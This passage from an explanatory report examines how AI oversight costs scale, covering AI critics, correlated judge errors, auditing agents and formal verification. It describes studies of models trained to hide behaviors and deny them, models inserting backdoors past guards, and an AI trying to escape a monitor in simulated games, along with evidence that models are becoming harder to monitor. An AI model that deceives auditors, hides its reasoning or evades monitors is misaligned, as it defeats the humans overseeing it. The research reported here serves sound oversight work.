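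CriticGPT invented many more bugs and made many more trivial complaints than people did, and teams of a person and CriticGPT fell in between. Adding a person reduced both problems but didn't make the critiques more popular than CriticGPT's own. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones, and McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would be best for training.

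The human reviewers were contractors with a median of five years of Python experience, but they were sometimes unfamiliar with the software libraries involved. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique, which comes to about $42 at an assumed $50 an hour. If a reviewer catches 40 percent of serious bugs alone and 60 percent with a critic, the cost per bug caught falls from $104 to $69. But if the critic also invents two faults that take 10 minutes each to rule out, the cost rises to $97, which erases most of the saving.

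CriticGPT's success didn't extend to hard problems. When contractors had to choose which of two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem was correct, an early version of the critic didn't help them significantly.

People may also trust the AI too much. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people questioned GPT-4 about problems it got right 75 percent of the time. Seeing arguments for both answers beforehand helped them when the model was wrong, but gave no advantage overall. In a second experiment, people became more confident in the model's answers after doing online research, even when the answers were wrong.

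Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both people alone and models alone. On factual questions, participants who talked with the model longer were less likely to be right. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest, a strategy that works only while people know things the model doesn't.

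Researchers use the term "scalable oversight protocols" for methods of supervising more capable systems. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI developer using them in production. AI-generated labels, by contrast, are already a routine part of training.

### Critics that choose what people see

McAleese and colleagues also used CriticGPT to look for mistakes in ChatGPT's training data. They ran it on answers that a human annotator had rated flawless and had people review the ones where it reported a problem. In 24 percent of those reviews, the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second annotators who checked flawless-rated answers without a critic gave similarly poor ratings 6 percent of the time. Finding one bad label therefore took about 4 reviews with the critic and 17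 without it. Reviewers could see the critique, so its influence on them may explain some of the difference.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested dividing the work between people and an AI critic according to the critic's confidence. The critic, from Google DeepMind, checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers for factual accuracy. It rated each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid ratings that agreed with the most common one. If confidence was 62 percent or less, people rated the sentence instead.

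Only 280 sentences went to human raters. The AI was right on 60.5 percent of these and the majority of human raters on 71.3 percent, although the AI was more accurate overall. The labor cost in the table is an estimate based on the experiment's averages of 5.5 ratings per sentence and 25.2 ratings per hour, at an assumed $12 an hour.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct ratings | Hours of human work | Labor cost |
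|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rate everything | 80.6% | 1,546 | 419 | $5,020 |
| AI rates everything | 87.7% | 1,682 | 0 | $0 |
| People rate the 280 doubtful sentences | 89.3% | 1,713 | 61 | $730 |
| The same, with evidence from the AI's searches | 91.3% | 1,751 | 61 | $730 |

Human review costs about $24 for each correct rating it adds over using the AI alone, or $11 if people see the evidence and it doesn't slow them down. These figures leave out the cost of running the AI 50 times per sentence and of collecting the high-quality human labels used to measure accuracy. The gain is also probably a little overstated, since Jain and colleagues chose the 62 percent threshold using the same sentences they report results on.

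Showing raters search results and quotations improved their ratings, but adding the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence led them to rely too much on the AI. As the raters gained experience, even the search results and quotations stopped helping.

Auditing agents create cases as well as selecting them. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), Anthropic used such agents to test Claude Opus 4 before its release in 2025. A later system, Petri, has an auditor model invent scenarios, simulate the tools in them and hold long conversations with the model under test. People still supply the hypotheses. *ANCHOR* argues that existing auditors underestimate the danger from malicious users, because they either refuse to play that role or fail to get the model to do real harm.

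*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested these agents on 56 models trained to have hidden behaviors, such as secret political loyalties, and not to confess them. An investigator agent's success varied greatly with how the model had learned the behavior. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations, and more training against confession also made auditing harder.

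This makes the cost of finding a problem hard to predict. If an audit costs $100 and detects half of all hidden behaviors, finding one costs an average of $200 when every audited model has one. At a detection rate of 10 percent, it costs $1,000, and most audits would make the model look safe when it isn't.

### Shared blind spots

The main objection to AI critics is that they may miss the mistakes of the models they judge, because both learn from similar data by similar methods. Overall accuracy can hide this problem. If a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, a critic that approves every good answer but catches only 40 of the wrong ones is 94 percent accurate. A person who catches 90 of the wrong answers but rejects 50 good ones is also 94 percent accurate, and is far more useful if wrong answers are dangerous.

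*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marked a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. The effect was greatest for models from the judge's own company or family. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, which is a serious weakness if developers want to use older models to supervise newer ones. In medicine, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a judge from the same family as the model it checks may give high scores to text whose errors neither model can recognize. It also notes that judges sometimes fabricate flaws.

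Using several critics helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated how many independent judges would provide as much information as a group of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten small judges had a correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91 to 93 percent accurate on the same kind of test, but their correlation was 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. A developer who pays for all three therefore pays more than twice as much per independent judge as if the three were fully independent. Hossain and colleagues also cite *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) for the finding that models' errors become more similar as they become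 more capable.

A critic with a different design may still make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the language models repeated 96 percent of the errors about which Jev was most confident, compared with about 50 percent expected if the errors were independent. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to a language model cut costs by more than half on most tests. But with the cheaper language models, it never raised accuracy by more than 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

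Some of these shared errors may be disputes about the right answer. Of the 72 confident errors on items rated by several people, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The true overlap is therefore uncertain, although the judges also shared mistakes on items where the raters were unanimous.

One option is to use more varied critics. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But on a general test, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok. The mixed group did better on safety comparisons, where the leading models were much less accurate, scoring 71.3 percent compared with 68.0 percent. Variety may help most where no single critic is very good.

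Another reply is to have people audit a sample of the critic's work. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes that AI rate a large set of answers and experts rate a carefully chosen part of it, with the experts' ratings used to correct the result. For example, if a critic approves 90 percent of 10,000 answers, but in a random sample its approval rate is 6 points higher than the experts', the corrected estimate is 84 percent. In the simplest version, if r is the correlation between the critic's and the experts' ratings, using the critic reduces the number of expert ratings needed for a given precision by a fraction of about r². A correlation of 0.8 reduces it by 64 percent, and a correlation of 0.5 by only 25 percent.

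This corrects the average but leaves the critic's individual errors in the training data. Random audits can also miss rare faults that the critic can't detect. If one answer in 1,000 has such a fault, an audit of 500 answers has a 39 percent chance of including one.

The auditors also need to be people. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) used Claude Fable 5.1 in place of the second human reviewer its plan had called for. The model agreed with the first reviewer only 58 percent of the time on one test. People made all the final decisions, and the paper warns that an AI reviewer may fail in the same ways as the judges under study.

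Developers can also test critics on cases with known answers, as OpenAI did with inserted bugs. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a similar test of whether an AI reviewer would report errors that a model had planted in research papers. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked leading models to choose between two research plans that differed by one serious flaw, and the models missed many of the flaws. It calls these results optimistic because real plans can have several weaknesses and don't come with a sound version for comparison. McAleese and colleagues also caution that inserted bugs differ from the ones models make naturally.

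The known answers need checking too. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), specialists reviewed 56 problems from a physics benchmark and found errors in 21 of them. A critic tested on such problems could have a correct judgment marked wrong.

All of these checks need expert time, which can easily cost more than the critic. If a critic costs 1 cent per judgment and experts audit 2 percent of its judgments at $10 each, the average cost per judgment is 21 cents, of which 20 cents pays for the experts.

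## Testing whether oversight costs grow more slowly than capability

AI critics make many checks cheaper, but a developer's total spending on oversight can still rise. If each check costs half as much and the developer runs ten times as many, it spends five times as much. Oversight costs have still grown more slowly than capability if capability has grown more than fivefold over the same period.

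### Choosing a measure of capability

Elasticity is the percentage change in oversight cost for a 1 percent change in capability. For large changes between two dates, the usual formula compares logarithms:

elasticity = ln(new cost ÷ old cost) ÷ ln(new capability ÷ old capability)

If capability doubles and cost rises by half, the elasticity is 0.58, so growth is sublinear.

The formula uses a ratio of capabilities, which is meaningful only if capability is measured on a scale with a true zero. Training compute has one, since zero operations means no training. So does time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Index scores usually don't. With Elo ratings, for example, the predicted rate at which one model beats another depends only on the difference between their ratings, so adding 1,000 points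 to every rating would change the ratios without changing any prediction.

The table describes an imaginary model that costs three times as much to oversee as its predecessor.

| Measure of capability | Old model | New model | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 0.48 |
| Time horizon | 4 hours | 16 hours | 0.79 |
| Elo rating | 1,200 | 1,400 | 7.1 |
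| Elo rating minus 1,000 | 200 | 400 | 1.6 |
| Elo rating minus 1,150 | 50 | 250 | 0.68 |

The three Elo rows describe the same two models and the same skill gap, yet the elasticity can be above or below 1 depending on where the scale starts. "Linear in capability" therefore has no fixed meaning for an index. Saying that cost triples for every 200 points does make sense. Ratings can also be converted into odds of winning a comparison, which rise tenfold for every 400 points. That gives an elasticity of 0.95 here, but few people would define capability that way.

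Even measures with a true zero can give different results. Training compute measures the computation used to train a model, but better algorithms can raise capability without more compute. Time horizon measures what the model can do, but it depends on the chosen tasks and success rate. It is probably the better measure for agents, because longer tasks usually leave more work to check. Choosing the capability measure that grew fastest can make oversight costs seem to grow relatively slowly, so an elasticity is hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses.

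### A model of the total cost

Suppose that monitors check V items a month, such as agent sessions. Each automated check costs a, the monitors escalate a fraction e of the items, and each escalated case costs h in human time. Then

total cost = V × (a + e × h)

For small changes, the growth rates add up. If A is the automated share of the total,

growth in cost = growth in V + A × growth in a + (1 − A) × (growth in e + growth in h)

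Total oversight cost grows more slowly than capability when the percentage growth in volume plus the percentage growth in cost per item is less than the percentage growth in capability. If volume grows by 10 percent while capability grows by 5 percent, the cost per item has to fall by more than about 5 percent. If the cost per item stays the same, the elasticity of total cost equals the elasticity of volume.

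If a developer's volume rises tenfold, from 10 million to 100 million items a month, while its escalation rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20,000, the number of cases people review halves, from 10,000 to 5,000 a month. Monitoring compute still rises tenfold if each item takes as much compute as before.

The effect on the total depends on how the developer initially divided its spending. The table assumes that each case takes five minutes of human time, which costs $5 at $60 an hour, and that the time horizon quadruples over the same period.

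| Automated cost per item | Total before | Total after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 cents | $51,000 | $35,000 | −0.27 |
| 0.05 cents | $55,000 | $75,000 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 cents | $100,000 | $525,000 | 1.20 |

The total cost of oversight falls only if automated checks made up less than 5.3 percent of it at the start, and it grows sublinearly only if they made up less than 37 percent.

Savings from fewer escalations also run out. At 0.05 cents per item, automated checks eventually make up two thirds of the total cost. Suppose volume then rises tenfold again and the escalation rate falls another 20-fold, to 1 in 400,000. Human review falls to $12,500, but automated checks now cost $500,000, and the total is 6.8 times what it was. If the time horizon has quadrupled again, the elasticity for this second period is 1.39, even though the escalation rate fell by the same factor as before.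 Once human review is such a small share of the total cost, the developer can save much more only by making automated checks cheaper or running fewer of them.

### The case for sublinear growth

The argument that oversight will grow more slowly than capability has four premises:

1. Checking a piece of work is easier than doing it.
2. AI critics get cheaper.
3. A shrinking fraction of cases needs a person.
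4. The volume of work doesn't grow fast enough to cancel the savings.

Easy checking alone doesn't make oversight costs grow more slowly than capability. If a check always costs a tenth as much as the work, both costs grow at the same rate. Slower growth requires the cost per item to keep falling relative to capability, or the number of items to grow more slowly than capability.

### Proofs that a computer can check

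The best evidence that checking is easier than doing comes from formal verification. Someone writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what a program must do. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program meets it, and a proof checker tests every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models because it doesn't matter if they write nonsense, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

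Writing the proofs for formal verification used to take a great deal of labor. The core of the operating system seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C code. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

In October 2026 Anthropic and the startup Theorem published proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents them as evidence that verification no longer takes years of expert effort. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news item. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the figure at a billion lines,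 which may include discarded drafts. A person reading 1,000 lines an hour would need about 90 working years to read 180 million lines once, but nobody has to read them because a proof checker verifies them.

The comparison with seL4 somewhat exaggerates the savings because the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification says for every input. The library proofs show only that the program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, so a compression library could pass and still return the wrong file. They cover 239 entry points that programmers had already set up for testing, for inputs under 64 MB in a modeled computing environment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

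Anthropic and Theorem also saved much of the work of deciding what to prove. According to OpenNET, they automatically converted existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs, into formal specifications. They left out problems with threads, dynamic linking and faulty hardware. In another part of the project, Claude wrote a Python interpreter with a proof that it behaves like the standard one. The team still compared the two on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results matched for 99.95 percent of them, and the differences in the remaining roughly 850 were known edge cases.

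Mathematics is an even better example of checking that takes little effort, because the statement to be proved can be very short. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude worked for 11 days, largely on its own, and wrote 13 million lines of proof with 29,500 intermediate theorems. People needed months to verify Andrew Wiles's original 129 pages. To trust the computer-checked version, they need to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses, because the proof checker verifies the rest.

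The company Theorem makes the most direct claim of sublinear oversight. In its *lf-lean*, people write one generator that produces the specification for every task of a given kind, here translating proofs from one formal language to another. Human effort then stays constant no matter how many of these tasks the AI completes. Theorem reports a 350-fold speedup over manual verification.

Even if human effort stays constant, the total cost eventually grows almost in proportion to the number of tasks, because computers still have to check every task. Suppose the generator costs $100,000 of expert time and each task costs $10 to check. At 1,000 tasks, expert time accounts for most of the $110,000 total, and 1 percent more tasks raises the cost by 0.09 percent. At 100,000 tasks, the total is $1.1 million, and 1 percent more tasks raises it by 0.91 percent. The average cost per task has fallen from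 $110 to $11, but it can't fall below $10 unless the checks get cheaper.

### Work without a formal specification

As proofs take less effort to produce, deciding what to prove takes up more of the effort that remains. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue this in detail in *The proof is in the spec*. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but much of their evidence comes from academic tests.

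In one test, Claude had to write a formal specification of Etcd, a data store that keeps copies on several machines in agreement. It essentially reproduced the specification from the paper that introduced the method Etcd uses. The result passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's actual code. Specifications written by leading AI models scored near 100 percent on syntax but only about 46 percent on matching the real program.

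A checker can also accept a true theorem that doesn't express the intended claim. One AI system had to formalize a deliberately wrong calculation: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. But the system declared x to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

Such errors seem to be common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent that got 89.5 percent of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile but stayed faithful to the original in only 60.5 percent. If both percentages cover the same statements, about a third of those that compiled meant something else. In another study, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications. If 30 out of 100 specifications are faulty, such judges would miss 7 or 8 of them, and each of those could still receive a valid proof.

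Some requirements never appear in a specification. Wayne (2026), who teaches TLA+, a popular language for describing concurrent systems, points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that people must have a property in mind before they can verify it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find bugs that break a program's implicit rules and rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The simplest way worked best. AI can therefore check some work without a formal specification, although a search that finds no bugs is much weaker evidence of correctness than a proof.

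Much of AI oversight is even further from what a proof checker can handle. Nobody has a formal definition of a misleading summary, or of an agent that follows its instructions while working against their purpose. In these cases a developer has to rely on the judgment of a critic that is often less capable than the model it is judging.

### When the overseer is weaker

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested how well weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. In each game, a guard tries to catch or contain an opponent they call a Houdini.

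In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret killer through discussion and votes. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker model judges them. In Backdoor Code, the opponent must insert a hidden fault into a program. The altered program has to pass its ordinary tests, fail on an input the opponent chooses, and get past a guard that inspects the code. In Wargames, a role-play set over five simulated months, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens.

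Engels and colleagues gave every model two Elo ratings in each game, one as guard and one as opponent. With guard rating G and opponent rating H,

guard's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

A guard with the same rating in the game as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins one time in 11. The researchers plotted these ratings against general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They expected a flat line for models too weak to play, then a straight rise, then another flat line once models play as well as the game allows. A simple counting game showed all three phases. For the oversight games, they fitted simpler lines where the data didn't show every phase.

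| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Guard's success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improve, guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Monitors improve, escaping AIs barely do | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7 percent is barely above the 50 percent a judge would get by guessing, though it is far higher than the other results. In Backdoor Code, the stronger attackers did better because they were more likely to produce a backdoor that worked, not because they were better at hiding a working one.

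The success rates already assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose the gap is 400 points, each point of general ability is worth one point in the game, and guards have a 400-point advantage over equally able opponents. A single step has a 50 percent chance of success. With two steps of 200 points, each has a 76 percent chance, and the chance that both succeed is 58 percent. Three equal steps lower the overall chance to 56 percent, so two steps are best.

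This has a direct consequence for cost. In games that strongly favor the guard, and again with one point of ability worth one point in the game, Engels and colleagues find that the best number of steps approaches

gap × ln(10) ÷ 400

or one more step for every 174 points. A gap between two ratings, unlike a rating, has a true zero, so the elasticity of steps with respect to the gap is about 1. The elasticity of cost is probably higher, because the overseers in later steps are more capable and usually more expensive to run. In games that favor the opponent, a single step tends to work best, and paying for more would only lower the chance of success.

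Running more guards at once may not help much either. If each guard succeeds one time in ten and their errors are independent, it takes 29 guards to have a 95 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But real critics share blind spots. By the formula that Hossain and colleagues used, any number of judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 is worth at most about 1.8 independent judges.

The results deserve some caution because the success rates at 400 points come from extending the fitted lines beyond the tested range. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, according to a shorter summary also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, so the largest gap between any two was 274 points. The summary's finding that success falls to almost zero at about 1,000 points is an extrapolation too. The models are far weaker than today's, and they tried to deceive because a prompt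 told them to.

In three of the four games, guards gained more from general ability than their opponents did. A developer that upgrades its monitors whenever it upgrades its models could therefore see oversight improve, but it would have to keep paying for more capable monitors.

### Cheaper critics and harder jobs

The overhead of using critics has fallen a lot for jobs that stay the same. For Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous information, it fell from about 24 percent to about 1 percent in roughly a year. But the job keeps changing, and monitoring agents is harder. OpenAI's system for that adds roughly 20 percent.

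If a monitor's capability has to stay within a certain distance of the monitored model's, as the results of Engels and colleagues suggest, its price tends to follow that model's price. Monitoring then costs a constant percentage of inference spending, and that percentage has to fall for monitoring costs to grow more slowly than inference costs. For example, if inference spending rises tenfold and monitoring falls from 20 to 5 percent of it, monitoring costs rise 2.5-fold, an elasticity of about 0.4 with respect to inference spending.

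Longer tasks raise monitoring costs if monitors re-read the whole session at every step. If a developer counts each session as one item, its automated cost per item could then rise as the time horizon grows, even if the price per token is falling.

### Fewer cases for people

Anthropic's monitors flag 100,000 transcripts each week and send about 50 of them to people. Escalation rates can therefore be very low, but a single month's figures don't show whether the rate is falling.

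A lower rate saves money safely only if the monitors still catch the harmful items. If 1 in 10,000 items is harmful, the 100 million items in the worked example contain 10,000 harmful ones. The 5,000 reviews can cover at most half of them, so the monitors would have to handle at least 5,000 correctly on their own.

The remaining cases may also take longer to review. A person can dismiss an obvious false alarm in a minute, but better monitors will filter those out. An agent that works for 16 hours also leaves more to investigate than one that works for 4. The next table shows how this could change the worked example if the time horizon again quadruples. The automated cost stays at 0.05 cents per item, so the total starts at $55,000.

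| Change to the worked example | Total after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| None | $75,000 | 0.22 |
| Each case takes four times as long | $150,000 | 0.72 |
| Escalation rate falls only to 1 in 5,000 | $150,000 | 0.72 |
| Both | $450,000 | 1.52 |

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has evidence that AI models are becoming harder to monitor, which might force a developer to accept a higher escalation rate. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitors often read the reasoning that an agent writes down as it plans its actions, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). These monitors work less well if that reasoning reveals less.

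In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. UK AISI had warned in May that oversight could degrade in this way, drawing on 25 expert interviews described in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*. In the underlying report, *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) also judged that methods for reading a model's internal computations were not yet mature enough to compensate.

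These findings cover how well monitors can work but not what they cost. A developer whose models become harder to monitor can pay for stronger monitors, send more cases to human reviewers, or accept that it will miss more misbehavior. In the last case, its spending may stay flat, which would make its elasticity look excellent. A fair test must therefore hold oversight quality constant, for example by comparing what it costs at two dates to catch 95 percent of a given kind of misbehavior at the same false-alarm rate.

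### Volume and the shortage of reviewers

The premise about volume is the easiest to doubt, because AI can produce work much faster than people can check it. Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search 281 open-source projects for security flaws. By May 22, 2026, the search had turned up 23,019 possible flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them, or 8 percent, and confirmed 1,726. Anthropic attributed the backlog to a shortage of people to check the work.

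If each candidate takes two hours to review, the remaining 21,119 would take about 21 person-years, roughly as much labor as the seL4 proof. More work follows the review. The projects' maintainers had received 1,596 reports and acknowledged 1,451, but only 97 fixes had gone into the software.

Finding bugs may be an unusually bad case, since each candidate needs attention and 91 percent of the reviewed ones were real. A monitor that reads mostly harmless conversations can safely ignore nearly all of them. But the example shows that the amount to check can depend on what models can do as well as on how many customers a company has, because a weaker model would have found fewer flaws.

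Total oversight costs also depend on how much AI systems are used. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in December 2025 that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. If time horizons grow at that rate, they rise 2.8-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year. If the volume of work to check grew as fast as that spending, its elasticity with respect to time horizons would be 1.33, and the cost per item would have to fall by more than 29 percent a year for total costs to grow more slowly than time horizons. That is plausible, given how quickly classifiers became cheaper, but a developer would have to achieve it every year and across every kind of check.

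### The missing measurement

No AI developer has published the figures needed to calculate the actual elasticity. The calculation requires the cost of the same kind of oversight at two or more dates, a consistent measure of capability, and some evidence that the checks remained equally good. The published figures for safety research, OpenAI's agent monitoring and Anthropic's human review each cover a single period.

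Anthropic's classifiers come closest to providing a test. Their overhead fell about 24-fold, so Anthropic's total spending on this kind of monitoring also fell unless the compute used by the monitored traffic grew more than 24-fold. Capability rose over the same period, so the elasticity of cost with respect to capability was probably negative for this one job. This result can't be extended to all oversight, particularly because an overhead of 1 percent can't fall by another 23 percentage points.

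The search for security flaws could eventually provide data on human checking over time. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines how the program counts candidates, confirmed flaws and reports, and gives its progress as of November 2, 2026. Comparing those counts with the ones from May would show whether reviewers are catching up. Estimating a cost from the counts would require knowing how many hours reviewers spent and separating growth in the program from growth in the model's ability.

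The effects of capability and volume are generally hard to separate. If a company doubles its number of customers without changing its model, its monitoring bill might double too, and anyone simply comparing the two years would attribute the increase to capability. A better method is to calculate one elasticity for the cost per item and another for volume, then add them.

Precise estimates would also take time. If each cost figure has a standard error of 20 percent, an elasticity measured while capability quadruples has a margin of error of about 0.4 at 95 percent confidence, so an estimate of 0.8 would not rule out a true value above 1. If capability grows by only 50 percent, the margin is about 1.4. With capability doubling every eight months, a developer would need to keep its definitions unchanged for 16 months to get even the 0.4 margin from two measurements.

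## Judging proposed targets for the safety share

Nobody has measured how fast the compute and labor needed for adequate oversight grow with capability, so no formula gives the amount a developer should devote to it. Several proposals simply name a share of compute for safety. To judge one, a reader needs to know what work counts as safety, which other use would lose compute, whether the share changes as models improve, and what the extra work should achieve.

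Existing commitments are vaguer than the proposed targets. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies joined in September doesn't specify an amount of compute for safety research.

Proposed targets are often percentages of different totals. In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests using 25 percent of all compute for safety research. In Dean and Larsen's sample report, research takes 68 percent of compute, so a third of research compute would be about 23 percent of all compute, close to the AI Futures Project's target.

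### Who gives up the compute

The economist Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, published in October 2026 and revised in November, models an AI company that gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all mental work. The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. In each month,

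hazard = (risk at the current capability + risk per advance × pace of advance) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard from then on, so knowledge gained early reduces it for longer. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Extra compute for safety can come from serving customers or from capability research. Taking it from customer service leaves the release dates of new models unchanged, but customers get less service in the meantime. Taking it from capability research slows progress. This gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but the company also spends longer at each level, and customers wait longer for better models.

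Customers may also be waiting for more compute. In the model, capability research stops when the 18 months of progress are complete, which frees the compute it was using. If customers can use all of that compute, their share jumps to 95 percent, and every month of delay harms them a lot. If they can't use any of it, perhaps because the chips suit training better, delay does much less harm.

The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of compute into safety at a company that already gives it 14.8 percent.

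| Source of the extra point | Reduction in H | Customer services lost | Reduction in H per 1% of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 1.26% | 0.026 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed compute | 0.041 | 2.11% | 0.019 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of it | 0.041 | 1.18% | 0.035 |

*Services lost are a share of what customers would receive over the 18 months at full speed.*

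In every row, taking the point from capability research reduces hazard more than taking it from customers, but it is cheaper only in the last row. The two sources cost the same when the customer share after capability research stops is 63.5 percent. Customers are the cheaper source above that share, and capability research should contribute too if the share is lower.

The threshold depends heavily on assumptions that are hard to check. The baseline assumes that the value of customer service grows with the square root of the compute used to provide it. If the value grows with the fourth root instead, capability research is always cheaper. If it grows with the three-quarters power, customers are cheaper even when they can use none of the freed compute.

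The best source of extra safety compute also depends on the starting allocation. When capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute, a small cut to it delays progress so little that the extra should come from research, however much compute customers can use. Gan cites Anthropic's stock-market registration statement, which implies that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. These figures suggest that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from research, though the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

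### What the extra safety compute buys

In the baseline, a regulator lets customers lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about 2.1 months of average service. No advance in capability may arrive more than 12 months late. Cutting customers' compute from 45 to 35.2 percent raises safety's share to 14.8 percent and reaches the limit on lost services, since 1 − √(35.2 ÷ 45) is about 11.5 percent.

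The regulator can also vary the share over time at the same total cost to customers. The last two columns show the probability of catastrophe for two starting assumptions.

| Customer-funded rule | Safety's share of compute | If 75% at full speed | If 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra safety work | 5% | 75% | 25% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 58% | 16% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52% | 14% |
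| Twelve stages | Over a third, falling to 5% | 51% | 14% |

The drops from 75 to 51 percent and from 25 to 14 percent both correspond to a fall in H of about 49 percent, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second. Using the safety compute early accounts for nearly 7 of the 24 percentage points in the first case. Also allowing cuts to capability research would lower the 51 percent by less than one percentage point.

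These results rest on the following assumptions:

- A 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, or from 25 to 10 percent in the lower case. This sets how quickly safety research reduces hazard.
- Half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share.
- Half of the hazard comes from time spent at each level of capability and half from the advances themselves. Three quarters of it falls in the second half of the capability gains.
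- The company's compute doubles every six months. By the end, better models make capability research and customer service ten times as productive for the same compute.
- Safety knowledge never goes out of date, and the danger ends when the 18 months of progress are complete.
- There is only one company, and a regulator can see and control how it uses its compute. The 12-month limit on delays stands in for its rivals.

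The result depends heavily on the first assumption, which has little support. The AI Futures Project offered the 75 and 40 percent figures "for the sake of example", and its 40 percent described a system of continuing risk assessments. Gan chose to treat that as the effect of a pause. If the pause left a 50 percent risk, the twelve-stage rule would end at 58 percent instead of 51, and if it left 30 percent, the rule would end at 43 percent.

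The model's assumption that the danger ends matters even more. In a variant where the danger continues, the best fixed rule at the same cost to customers leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. The model is therefore more useful for comparing ways to fund and time safety work than for predicting what a given safety share would achieve.

### Cutting capability research to gain time

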